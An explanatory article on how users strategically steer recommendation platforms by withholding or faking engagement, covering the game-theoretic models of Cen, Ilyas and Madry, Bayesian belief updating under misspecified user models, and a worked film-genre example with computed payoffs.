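# How users strategically shape what a recommendation platform learns about them

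## How platforms infer tastes from behaviour, and what a strategic user does about it

Recommendation platforms such as TikTok, Netflix, Spotify and Instagram decide what to show each person by estimating their tastes from past behaviour, including clicks, likes, skips and minutes watched. Many users know this, and some act on it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Instagram user who is shown a cat video they would enjoy. The user scrolls past because they expect a click to fill their feed with cats, and they prefer many other kinds of video. Instagram now has a small piece of misleading evidence that the user does not like cat videos, and the later feed may suit them better as a result.

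Researchers call this strategic behaviour, or strategization. Users who do it give up something they enjoy now for a better feed that they may never get, and platforms end up learning from data that users have partly shaped on purpose.

### The feedback loop

The platform shows an item, and the user watches it, skips it, likes it or does nothing. The platform then updates its estimate of the user's tastes and picks the next item. At first, in what is called the cold start, it knows little about a new user. TikTok (2023) describes starting from the interests that a new user expresses and adjusting from there, and platforms commonly show newcomers a wide range of items to find out what they like. Recommendations shape much of what people watch. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, cite a 2015 study in which recommendations accounted for 80% of the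 hours streamed on Netflix.

Platforms infer tastes partly from explicit signals, which users give as feedback, such as likes, follows and comments. They also use implicit signals, which are by-products of use, such as how long somebody watched before scrolling on. TikTok relies heavily on viewing time alongside likes and follows, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) (the FYP, or For You page, is TikTok's main feed). The feed code that X published in 2026 estimates the probability of 15 reactions to each candidate post, including a like, a reply, time spent on the post, a mute, a block and a press of "not interested", according to the trade news site PPC Land. Users give up less when they steer a feed with likes than with viewing time, because they can give or withhold a like without changing what they watch, but have to miss part of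 a video to cut their viewing time short.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) applies the feedback loop to a field experiment that temporarily boosted one category of content. Users' responses to the boosted videos can enter the data from which the platform learns, and so change what it shows them after the boost ends. The framework predicts larger effects for users whose tastes the platform is less certain about. Wrong estimates can also persist, because a platform that stops showing someone a kind of video stops collecting the reactions that would correct the mistake.

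### The exogeneity assumption

To infer tastes from behaviour, designers usually assume that a user's reaction to an item depends on the user and the item, not on the algorithm that recommended it. This is called the exogeneity assumption. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) illustrate it in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* with someone who skips a YouTube video. If the assumption holds, that person would have skipped the video whichever algorithm recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to taste and choose future videos accordingly.

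Assuming that users' reactions don't depend on the algorithm is useful in practice. Data from today's algorithm then also predict how people would react under a different one, and an engineer can compare two candidate algorithms by the clicks they draw. Without this assumption, a click may reflect the item or what the user thinks the click will lead to, and the platform can't tell which from the click alone.

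The user in the cat case violates the assumption, because they would have watched the video on a service that kept no record.

### Naive and strategic users

A naive user (also called "myopic" in the literature) always takes the action that is best right now, ignoring its effect on later recommendations. A strategic user chooses actions partly for that effect.

Cen and colleagues draw from this two observable differences between naive and strategic users. A strategic user may change their behaviour after learning something new about how the algorithm works, while a naive user will not. A strategic user may also act differently depending on whether a session is the last one or the first of hundreds, which makes no difference to a naive user. On the last item, there is no later feed to improve, so a strategic user acts exactly as a naive one would.

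A strategic user acts on a belief about the algorithm, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose two people enjoy a cat video equally, but neither wants to see more like it. One thinks that Instagram tracks viewing time, so she stops the video early. The other thinks that it counts only likes and comments, so he watches to the end but doesn't like the video. Instagram then records different behaviour for two people with the same tastes.

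Some users withhold engagement, as in the cat example. A Spotify listener, for instance, ignores a guilty-pleasure song for fear of hearing too many like it. Others exaggerate their interest. A TikTok user hearts a video they did not enjoy because they like its creator and want to see more of that person's work. One respondent to the survey by Haupt and colleagues starts liking animal videos and comedy when the feed gets too dark. Another makes sure to watch videos of the "correct" category to the end, interested or not.

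Private browsing and separate accounts let users view an item without adding their reaction to their main profile. Participants told Cen and colleagues that they use incognito mode for things they only want to check, and one keeps many YouTube accounts so that opening a friend's link doesn't affect their recommendations. The drawback is inconvenience more than lost enjoyment. A few people give the platform misleading signals instead. One participant likes things they dislike, dislikes things they like, and uses their subscriptions to find what they want to see.

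*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), an overview of research problems in the field, predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically. Where users are strategic, it expects their behaviour to be limited and fairly cooperative, often an attempt to promote a favourite creator, because people face severe limits on how much they can work out. However, roughly half of the respondents in the surveys by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues described steering their feeds, which suggests that the behaviour is not rare. The point about limits is harder to dismiss, but users can be strategic with very little calculation. Someone who acts on a rough idea of what the algorithm does meets the definition, even if they do it badly. The platform may also fail to respond. Some TikTok users complain, Ars Technica reports, that skipping videos and pressing "not interested" makes little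 difference.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

In economics, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do, even if they all have the same goal. Haupt and colleagues assume that the platform and the user want the same thing, and still find that strategic behaviour can do harm.

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. In the cat case, with invented numbers, watching the video is worth 1 and skipping it is worth 0. Watching leads to a feed of only cats, where each later item is worth 0.4, and skipping leads to a mixed feed, where each is worth 0.6. With nine items to come, watching brings 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 and skipping brings 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Skipping is then the user's best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff given what the other side does. With only three items to come, watching has the higher payoff, 2.2 against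 1.8. An equilibrium is when every party plays a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing their action alone.

In the models of Haupt and colleagues and of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, the platform first commits to a rule for turning reactions into recommendations. The user, knowing the rule, then decides how to react. This is a Stackelberg game, with the platform as leader and the user as follower, so the platform does best when it chooses its rule with the user's response in mind. Haupt and colleagues also work out what happens when the platform instead sets its rule as if every user were naive.

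People tend to care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones, and discounting models this. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks a payoff once for each step of delay, so at a factor of 0.9 the next item counts for 0.9 of its value and the one after that for 0.81. Suppose the cat lover's feed never ends. Skipping the video gains 0.2 on every later item, which adds up to 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, more than the 1 the user gives up by skipping. At a factor of 0.8 the gains total only 0.8, so the user should watch the video.

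Cen, Ilyas and Mądry leave out discounting. Their strategic user considers only the long-run payoff, on the view that people think about how a platform uses their data but hardly about when. If a platform waits a while before using new reactions, steering becomes less attractive to a user who discounts later payoffs, but not to one who considers only the long run.

### Behaviour that only looks strategic

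A user can produce a record like the cat lover's without planning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host takes this for enthusiasm and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. The guest has inconsistent preferences, because an impulsive self eats while a reflective self would rather stop. Eating the chips goes against the guest's considered wishes, whereas the cat lover acts on theirs over a longer stretch of time. The guest might also eat the chips whoever was hosting, in which case the exogeneity assumption holds. But the example violates revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

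Cen, Ilyas and Mądry point out that inconsistent preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic behaviour. A person can understand that watching a video brings more like it and still do nothing about it. One TikTok user told Haupt and colleagues that certain videos kept appearing because the user almost always got "sucked into watching them", which the platform treats as liking them.

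Tastes can also change, and the platform may cause the change. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user for whom a running tally of past choices determines how appealing every other item is, and so the odds of what they choose next. This alone can produce a "rabbit hole", in which some kinds of content reinforce each other and crowd out the rest. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add that a system built to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content suits them. In their simulations, such systems made users' tastes more alike, and short-sighted systems did so to a lesser degree. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how often this happens on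 real platforms.

The exogeneity assumption also fails when recommendations change users' tastes, because a user's reaction today then depends on what the algorithm showed them earlier. A failure of exogeneity therefore doesn't prove that users are acting strategically. In principle, a private mode would distinguish the two cases, because a user who avoids cat videos only to influence their recommendations would still watch them there, while a user who has lost interest in cats would not.

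*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a borderline case of strategic behaviour. Its users look ahead, as strategic users do, and sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that repeated exposure doesn't pull their opinions too far from where they began. But they would have reason to do this even if the platform learned nothing from it.

A missing like may also mean nothing. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) give each piece of content a feedback rate, the probability that showing it produces a reaction the platform can observe. A controversial post draws comments from people who hate it, while viewers of a good educational video may be satisfied but not react. If a platform shows a video with a 5% feedback rate 1,000 times, it should expect 50 reactions, however much people valued the video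 the other 950 times.

Differences in how often items receive feedback can affect what people see even when the platform's only aim is to please them. Dai and colleagues studied no-regret learners, algorithms whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The users in their model do not try to influence the platform. When an item's feedback rate rose, some of these algorithms showed it more often, some less often, and some about as often as before.

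### Strategic classification

An older line of research does study people who plan around an algorithm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in the family home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who find out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting a player called Contestant, who can then change their features at some loss of payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection will make a change that secures acceptance if the loss is less than 2. This is also a Stackelberg game, with Jury as leader.

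In strategic classification, a contestant wants one favourable decision, whether or not it is deserved. No single feed is favourable to everybody in that way. A cat lover usually wants the platform to get their tastes right, and misreports them because they expect an honest click to bring too many cat videos. Cen and colleagues note that a later version of strategic classification, by Levanon and Rosenfeld, comes closer to this case because people in it try to bring about the correct decision. But that version still concerns a single prediction, whereas a platform keeps deciding what to show, and each of the user's reactions is both a choice about what to watch now and data for later recommendations.

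## The repeated game between a user and a learning platform

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model steering as a game between one user and one platform that meet over and over. Before the first round, the platform commits to a hypothesis class and an algorithm. The hypothesis class is its set of user models, each a candidate description of how the user responds to items. The algorithm is the rule that turns the platform's current belief about the user into recommendations. The user, who knows both, then decides how to react to whatever appears. Every round runs the same way:

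1. The platform draws an item Z at random, with probabilities that depend on its current belief.
2. The user responds with a reaction B, such as a click or a skip.
3. The user collects a payoff U(Z, B) and the platform a payoff V(Z, B), both between 0 and 1.
4. The platform updates its belief.

The platform's belief is a set of weights, one for each user model, that add up to 1. The same belief can lead to different recommendations, depending on the platform's algorithm. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trustworthy Data-Driven Algorithms*, a talk on the same model, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) give the example of a platform that believes a user likes cat videos. Its algorithm might recommend cat videos, or animal videos in general.

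The user's strategy, q, gives the probability of each possible reaction to every item the platform could show. For example, q(click | Z) = 1 means that the user always clicks on Z. User models have the same form, so the platform can compare them with the user's behaviour. A naive user's strategy is the same on every platform, while a strategic user's depends on the algorithm and the hypothesis class, so the platform has no fixed "true" behaviour to discover. If no user model matches q, the platform is misspecified.

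### Updating the belief

The platform updates by Bayes' rule. Write μₜ(m) for the weight on user model m in round t, and m(Bₜ | Zₜ) for the probability that m gave to the reaction the user actually had. The new weight is

μₜ₊₁(m) = μₜ(m) · m(Bₜ | Zₜ) ÷ Σ μₜ(m′) · m′(Bₜ | Zₜ),

where the sum runs over all user models m′. Models that gave the reaction a high probability gain weight from those that gave it a low one.

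A hypothetical platform has two models of a user. Under the cat-fan model, the user clicks on a cat video with probability 0.8 and on any other video with probability 0.2. Under the generalist model, the user clicks on any video with probability 0.5. The platform starts with a weight of 0.5 on each model.

- It shows a cat video and the user clicks. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the cat-fan model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the generalist model, so the weight on the cat-fan model rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.65 = 0.62.
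- It shows a second cat video and the user clicks again. The weight rises to 0.72.
- It shows a cooking video and the user clicks. The weight falls to 0.51, almost where it began.

If the user had skipped the first cat video, the products would have been 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weight on the cat-fan model would have dropped to 0.29. On this platform, skipping one cat video shifts the belief about twice as far as clicking on one, because cat fans rarely skip cat videos. The effect of withholding a click depends on the user models, which is one reason a strategic user wants to know them.

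### Where the belief settles

A misspecified platform cannot learn the truth, because the truth is not among the possibilities it considers, but it can still become certain of something false. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who thinks that its chance of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. After enough tosses, the observer is almost certain that it is 0.6, which fits best of the four. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally poorly, the observer's belief swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

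The measure of "bad" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one item, it is the sum over reactions of

q(B | Z) · ln[ q(B | Z) ÷ m(B | Z) ].

The divergence is zero when the model matches the user's behaviour exactly and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to what the user tends to do. For a whole feed, it is the average over items, weighted by how often the platform shows each one.

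Because of that weighting, the feed affects which model fits best. Suppose a naive user enjoys 70% of cat videos and 40% of other videos, and clicks on exactly the videos they enjoy. Their reaction to any given video is certain, so the divergence for that video is −ln of the probability the model gave to that reaction. On cat videos, the divergence averages 0.639 for the cat-fan model and 0.693 for the generalist model. On other videos, the averages are 0.778 and 0.693. The cat-fan model fits better on cat videos and worse on the rest, so its overall average is lower only if cat videos make up more than about 61% of the feed.

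Suppose the feed now depends on the platform's belief, with 80% cat videos when the platform is sure of the cat-fan model, 50% when it is sure of the generalist model, and a proportionate share in between. Either belief can then sustain itself, because the cat-fan model fits best at 80% and the generalist model fits best at 50%. Economists call this kind of resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium, meaning that the favoured model is the best fit to the data that acting on it produces. Chance reactions in the early rounds can decide which of the two beliefs the same platform settles on for the same user.

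A learner's choice can also produce data that favor a different choice. In a pricing example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can charge 2 or 10. The monopolist raises the price after seeing sales at 2 and cuts it after seeing sales at 10, so the price never settles. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry use a result from *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) to find what a platform can end up believing about a user. The method starts with a list of all the user models and removes any model that another model on the list beats, in KL divergence, at every belief the platform could hold over the listed models. This step is repeated with the remaining models until no more can be removed. If the platform's initial belief gave every model some weight, the total weight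 on the surviving models tends to 1. If only one model survives, the platform becomes certain of it.

Repeating the elimination matters because a shorter list of models allows the platform fewer beliefs, and so fewer feeds. For example, a keener user might enjoy 80% of cat videos and 40% of the rest, on a platform with a third model, the cat avoider, who clicks on 20% of cat videos and 80% of others and gets a feed with 20% cats. The first pass eliminates the cat-avoider model, because the generalist model fits this user better on every kind of video. It keeps the generalist model, which fits better than the cat-fan model when cats make up less than about 30% of the feed. But without the cat-avoider model, the platform will no longer consider any feed with less than half cats. The cat-fan model fits better on all the remaining feeds, so the second pass eliminates the generalist model.

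The proof adapts an argument that works for correctly specified learners. For them, the odds of a wrong model against the true one stay constant on average, so a standard theorem implies that the odds converge. This argument fails when learners are misspecified. Frick and colleagues show that wherever one model predicts strictly better than another, a small enough power of the odds on the worse model falls on average, so the theorem applies again.

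For the user who enjoys 70% of cat videos, elimination removes neither of the two models, because each does better than the other on some feeds. The theorem therefore does not determine which one the platform will settle on.

### What a strategic user maximises

A strategic user works out, for each strategy q, which models would survive and what feed would follow, and then picks the strategy with the best result. Formally, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry have the user choose q to maximise

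min over limiting beliefs μ of E[ U(Z, B) − λ · d(q, q_naive) ],

where the platform draws Z from the feed that goes with μ and the user draws B from q. The minimum makes the user cautious: if several limiting beliefs are possible, only the worst one counts. The last term is the effort cost. The distance d is the total variation distance between the user's reaction probabilities and a naive user's for the same item, which for clicks and skips is just the difference in click probability. The number λ sets how much each unit of distance costs. Enjoyment that the user gives up by skipping already lowers U, so λ stands for whatever else makes it tiresome to act against one's inclinations.

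Suppose the cat lover gets 0.3 from each cat video they enjoy, 1 from each other video they enjoy, and 0 from a skip. Clicks don't record how much the user enjoyed a video, so the platform can mistake frequent mild enjoyment for a strong preference. If the user is naive and the platform settles on the cat-fan model, the payoff per video is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.248. If it settles on the generalist model, the payoff is 0.305. Either can happen, so the naive user's worst-case payoff is 0.248.

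The user could instead click on only 65% of cat videos, skipping a few that they would have enjoyed. The cat-fan model's divergence on cats then rises to 0.708. This makes it worse than the generalist model on every kind of video, so the platform discards it. The platform settles on the half-cat feed, where the user gets 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2975 before subtracting effort. The deliberate skips make up 2.5% of the feed, so effort reduces this by 0.025λ, and the user gains from steering if λ is below about 2. Slightly fewer skips would also rule out the cat-fan model, so a user who optimised exactly would gain a little more.

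Much of this gain arises because the objective counts only the worst outcome. A naive user who got lucky would receive 0.305, more than the 0.2975 from steering. A user who weighs the possible outcomes by their probabilities would gain from steering only if the chance of ending up with the cat-heavy feed were above 13%, even when λ is zero. The worst-case rule means Cen, Ilyas and Mądry don't have to calculate such chances, but it overstates how often an ordinary person would steer.

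The payoff U also depends only on the current item and reaction. The model therefore can't represent a user who likes the first cat video of the evening but is sick of them by the tenth, unless an "item" is defined to include what came before it. Without that change, showing too many cat videos is bad for the user only because they take the place of something better.

### What the assumptions do, and which are doubtful

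Full knowledge of the platform is the least realistic assumption. To see that clicking on 65% of cat videos is enough, the user must know the click probabilities in both user models and the feed that goes with every belief. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry concede that this is a strong assumption, but say that imperfect knowledge, which they leave to later work, would only make the effects they describe worse. This is plausible for the platform's data, because users who misjudge the platform still change their clicks to steer it. But imperfect knowledge can also make steering less useful to the user, who may withhold too few clicks and get the same feed anyway. The version of the model behind Cen and colleagues' 2024 experiment drops the assumption but keeps the user's belief about the algorithm fixed, so a user who is wrong about it never finds out.

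A user with a stationary strategy reacts to a given item with the same probabilities in round 1 and round 1,000. This keeps the mathematics manageable, because the platform faces one stable pattern of behaviour, but it also rules out some obvious manoeuvres. Without this restriction, the cat lover could skip every cat video until the platform was nearly certain of the generalist model, and then click honestly. Honest clicks on a half-cat feed fit the generalist model better, so the feed would probably stay the same and the user would get the full 0.305.

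In an earlier version, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, a strategy maps the whole history to an action, and the user adds up payoffs over a set number of rounds. The 2024 version goes back to stationary strategies, and Cen and colleagues argue that this loses no generality because an item can always be defined to include the history. That argument is hard to apply to the 2023 model, where the items the platform draws depend only on its current belief, which is not a full record of the past.

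Assuming a finite set of user models limits realism more than it affects the idea. The assumption lets the elimination procedure finish after a limited number of steps, but real recommenders have parameters that vary continuously, and a finite list that approximates them closely is enormous. With only ten items, and click probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are about 26 billion possible user models. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest thinking of the belief as the parameters of a machine-learning model, and say that their findings can extend to other ways of updating. The theorem of Frick and colleagues also requires the feed to change smoothly with the belief, which is more troublesome in practice. A platform that always shows the single most promising item violates this condition, because its choice changes abruptly whenever a different item becomes the most promising.

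If payoffs count only in the limit, the rounds before the belief settles don't matter, however many there are. In the cat example, the odds in favour of the generalist model take about 150 videos on average to reach 1,000 to 1. A heavy TikTok user might watch that many in a day or two, but 150 films on Netflix would take most people years. Ignoring those rounds is reasonable only when learning is quick compared with how long the user expects to stay.

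*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses the order of moves by having users commit first to a way of engaging. The platform sees this in their data and makes its best response. Which order fits depends on the situation. The platform moves first when someone has used the same app for a year under the same ranking rule, but users move first when a company redesigns its feed around their long-standing habits.

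The model also has only one user. Many platforms use collaborative filtering, which infers a person's tastes partly from people with similar records. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) criticises existing models of strategic users for omitting collaborative filtering, because it lets other people's clicks change a user's feed regardless of what that user does.

### Hiring and ride-hailing

The "item" in the model can be any proposal that a platform makes based on past reactions, not just a video. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry apply the model to two kinds of work.

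On a hiring platform, the user is an employer. Each item is a set of job candidates with the platform's scores for them, and the reaction is whom the employer interviews and hires. The employer's payoff might be the number of successful hires, and the platform's might be a fee for each one. The user models describe the kinds of employer that the platform can represent. Like the cat lover who scrolls past a cat, a software firm that needs a single accountant might hire one elsewhere because it expects that hiring through the platform would lead to months of accountant recommendations.

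For a ride-hailing company such as Uber, the user is a driver and each item is an offered ride. The driver can accept it, decline it, or accept and then cancel. Uber's payoff could be a fixed share of the fare, while the driver's depends on the pay and perhaps on whether the ride leads towards home. In their talk, Cen and colleagues describe a driver who wants both long and short rides and learns that Uber models drivers' preferences as peaking at a single ride length. If Uber averaged the two, it would offer medium-length rides that don't suit the driver at any time of day, so the driver might do better to accept only long rides or only short ones.

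Some real rules for drivers fit the model less neatly. According to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021), Uber showed certain trip details only to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten offers, to try to get drivers to accept more rides. A driver who takes a bad fare to stay above the threshold is acting strategically, because the aim is to change what Uber shows later. But Uber can apply such a rule by counting accepted offers, without inferring anything about the driver's tastes.

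## A worked case: withholding clicks to be read as a different kind of viewer

In the cat example, much of the gain from steering came from the assumption that users plan for the worst outcome. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also give an example of a film platform where that assumption makes no difference, because a given pattern of clicks always leads the platform to the same belief about the user. Users can still gain in this example by ignoring films they like.

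The platform sorts its films into horror and comedy, and has three user models. Under the horror-only model, the user clicks on any horror film with a fixed probability, say 0.8, and never on a comedy. The comedy-only model is the reverse. Under the everything model, the user clicks on any film with probability 0.8.

Some of the time, the platform explores by showing a film drawn at random from the whole catalogue. Otherwise, it favours films in proportion to their predicted click probability. The user gets 1 for clicking a film they like, −1 for clicking one they dislike, and 0 for ignoring a film. The platform gets 1 for every click.

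In the paper's set-up, the user's taste depends on a distinction that the platform doesn't know about. Suppose the user likes only films from the 1980s. The catalogue has 100 horror films, 80 of them from the 1980s, and 100 comedies, 60 from the 1980s. These counts are invented, and the payoffs that follow are calculated from the model, not measured.

### Honest clicks and withheld clicks

A naive user clicks on every film they like, in both genres. The first comedy click rules out the horror-only model, which gave it a probability of zero, and the first horror click rules out the comedy-only model. Only the everything model remains, so the feed becomes an even mix of the two genres. The user likes 140 of the 200 films shown, a payoff of 0.70 per film.

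Suppose the user clicks on the horrors they like and ignores every comedy. The horror-only and everything models make the same predictions about horrors, so only comedies can separate them. The probability that the user ignores a comedy is 1 under the horror-only model and 0.2 under the everything model, so each ignored comedy multiplies the odds in favour of horror-only by five. If the two models start level and the platform explores 5% of the time, three ignored comedies raise the odds to 125 to 1, and the feed becomes about 97% horror. This takes about 26 films on average, and the user misses about two comedies they would have liked.

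Proposition 5.1 in the paper says that, in general, the platform settles on the single-genre model for a user who clicks in only that genre and on the everything model for a user who clicks in both. The convergence theorem of Frick and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that no model gives zero probability to something the user does. The proof therefore applies the theorem only to the models that remain after Bayes' rule has eliminated those that violate this assumption. Exploration guarantees that they are eventually eliminated, since it gives every film some chance of appearing.

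Once the platform is certain of the horror-only model, the feed is 97.5% horror and 2.5% comedy. The user likes 80% of the horror films and ignores the comedies, so the payoff before effort is 0.975 × 0.8 = 0.78. The effort penalty applies only to comedies that the user likes but ignores. Because the steering has left few comedies in the feed, these make up only 0.025 × 0.6 = 1.5% of it. The payoff after effort is therefore 0.78 − 0.015λ, and withholding beats naive clicking if λ is below about 5.3. At λ = 1, the effort of ignoring a film they like lowers the user's payoff by as much as the missed enjoyment does.

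The user has to withhold clicks in the right genre. Ignoring horror would produce a comedy feed worth 0.975 × 0.6 = 0.585, less than the user gets by clicking honestly.

### Where the gain runs out

Write a for the share of horrors the user likes, b for the smaller share of comedies, and ε for the exploration rate. With equal numbers of films in each genre, a naive user who likes some of both gets (a + b)/2. Withholding gives (1 − ε/2)a before effort, so it pays only if

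ε < 1 − b/a.

For the user who likes 80 horrors and 60 comedies, the limit is 25%. At that rate, one film in eight is a comedy that the user has to ignore, and the payoff falls to 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70, the same as for naive clicking. Effort lowers the limit to about 14% when λ = 1.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove a general version of this as Proposition 5.2. If the user likes a larger share of one genre than of the other, and the platform explores little enough, naive clicking is best only when every film the user likes is in one genre. Their proof leaves out the effort cost and uses a stricter bound on exploration than necessary. That bound is 12.5% here if the sizes in it are shares of the catalogue.

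A user who likes both genres equally has no reason to steer the platform towards either one. For example, someone who likes 80 horrors and 80 comedies gets 0.80 by clicking honestly and 0.78 by withholding clicks.

A user who likes only horrors also gains nothing by withholding clicks, because honest clicks already lead to the horror-only model and a payoff of 0.78. If that user also likes one comedy, a naive click on it leads to the everything model and lowers the payoff to 0.405. Ignoring the comedy keeps the payoff at 0.78. In this version of the model, users who almost fit a category gain the most from withholding. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry illustrate their result with a user of roughly this kind, who likes four-fifths of horrors and one-fifth of comedies. That user gets 0.5 by clicking honestly and about 0.8 by ignoring the comedies.

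### Why the platform gains too

The platform also does better when this user withholds clicks, because it receives 0.78 clicks per film instead of 0.70. Its payoff is never lower with a strategic user than with a naive one (Proposition 5.3). Neither user clicks on films they dislike, so the number of clicks equals the user's payoff before subtracting effort. A user who steers only when it raises their own payoff must therefore also raise the number of clicks.

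This result assumes that every click has the same value to the platform. If comedies carried more advertising, and a comedy click were worth 1.5 horror clicks, the naive user would bring the platform 0.85 per film and the strategic user still 0.78. The platform would lose from steering once a comedy click was worth more than about 1.27 horror clicks.

It also depends on whether withholding clicks leads to a feed that draws more clicks. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users whose opinions drift towards what they click on. In its simulations, the platform does best when users click at a fixed rate and worst when they click less and less. Even in the film example, the platform ends up certain that the user never clicks on comedies. This error can mislead it when it changes its algorithm or user models.

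### What one slip does

Because the horror-only model gives comedy clicks a probability of zero, a single click rules it out permanently, however many comedies the user has ignored before. Users sometimes click by mistake or lend their account to a friend. If the user slips on one comedy in 100, and comedies make up 2.5% of the feed, the first slip comes after 4,000 films on average. From then on, the feed is half comedy. The analysis counts only long-run payoffs, so a plan to withhold clicks with any chance of a slip is worth no more than naive clicking.

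Statisticians usually avoid probabilities of exactly zero for this reason. Suppose instead that the horror-only model gives comedy clicks a probability of 1%, and the comedy-only model does the same for horror clicks. An ignored comedy then multiplies the odds of the horror-only model against the everything model by 0.99 ÷ 0.2 = 4.95, and a comedy click divides them by 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80, so three ignored comedies are enough to offset one accidental comedy click.

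If the user clicks on a fraction c of the comedies they see, the horror-only model wins in the long run when

(1 − c) · ln 4.95 > c · ln 80,

which means when c is below about 27%. The mix of films in the feed doesn't affect this threshold, because the two models still agree about horrors. The comedy-only model is out of the running, since it fits the user's horror clicks badly.

The user who likes 60 comedies can therefore click on 26 of them and ignore the other 34. At 5% exploration, the payoff is again 0.78, and the effort penalty falls from 0.015λ to about 0.012λ. Withholding is now worthwhile up to an exploration rate of about 35%, because the user can click on some of the comedies that still appear.

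The user doesn't need to know the threshold either. Ignoring every comedy gives 0.77, only about 0.01 less than the best plan, so the general model's assumption of full knowledge matters less here.

Allowing for slips also removes some users' reason to click strategically. Someone who likes 80 horrors and 10 comedies clicks on 10% of comedies when clicking naively. That is well below the threshold, so the platform correctly classifies them as mainly a horror viewer. The same is true of the user in Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's illustration, who likes a fifth of comedies.

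The table gives payoffs per film at 5% exploration, before effort, for users who like 80 of the 100 horrors.

| Comedies liked, of 100 | Zero chance of out-of-genre clicks: naive | Zero chance: withholding | 1% chance of out-of-genre clicks: naive | 1% chance: withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | not needed | 0.77 | not needed |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.77 | not needed |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | not needed |
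| 30 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The naive user's payoff still drops suddenly, but now at the 27th comedy instead of the first. A user who likes 30 comedies can raise their payoff from 0.55 to 0.78 by not clicking on four of them.

The threshold depends on the invented 1%. It would be about 36% if the horror-only model gave comedy clicks a 5% probability, and about 19% at 0.1%. Even at one in a million, the user could click on about 11% of comedies without losing the horror feed. The claim that a single comedy click loses the feed holds only if the probability is exactly zero.

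### When withholding pays

Withholding clicks benefits the user when the platform's user models are coarse, the user's tastes are unequal, exploration is rare and withholding takes little effort. In the film example, coarseness matters most. If the platform sorted its films by decade instead of genre, the naive user's clicks would all fall in one category and the payoff would be 0.985 per film. Sorting by genre lowers that payoff by 0.285, and withholding recovers only 0.08 of the loss.

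More accurate models of the same two genres would help much less. Suppose the platform adds a fourth model, under which the user clicks on 80% of horror films and 60% of comedies, which exactly matches the naive user's click rate for each genre. The platform still shows films in proportion to predicted clicks, so about 43% of the feed is comedy and the naive payoff is 0.71. Withholding still gives 0.78, so the user has a reason to hide some of their tastes even from a platform that models them fairly well. This incentive disappears if the platform also changes its algorithm to show only the genre with the higher predicted click rate, except when exploring. Naive clicking then gives 0.795.

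Three user models is a simplification, but real systems do sort people into groups. *High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits* (2023) describes a common way to handle new users, which is to cluster existing users by their ratings and then infer a newcomer's group from their first few ratings. According to *Latent Bandits Revisited* (2020), this can quickly produce good recommendations if there are far fewer groups than items.

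Platforms can also use coarse methods after the cold start. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports live tests on a short-video platform with billions of users, where one component chose new interests to try based on a history of only two interest clusters. The platform also ran models trained on all of a user's positive feedback, which can draw finer distinctions. Withholding a few clicks is therefore probably more effective for a new user than for one with years of history.

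The exploration condition is harder to check against a real feed. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 TikTok users. They labelled a video personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked or watched to the end. After allowing for chance matches, they concluded that TikTok exploited users' known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos.

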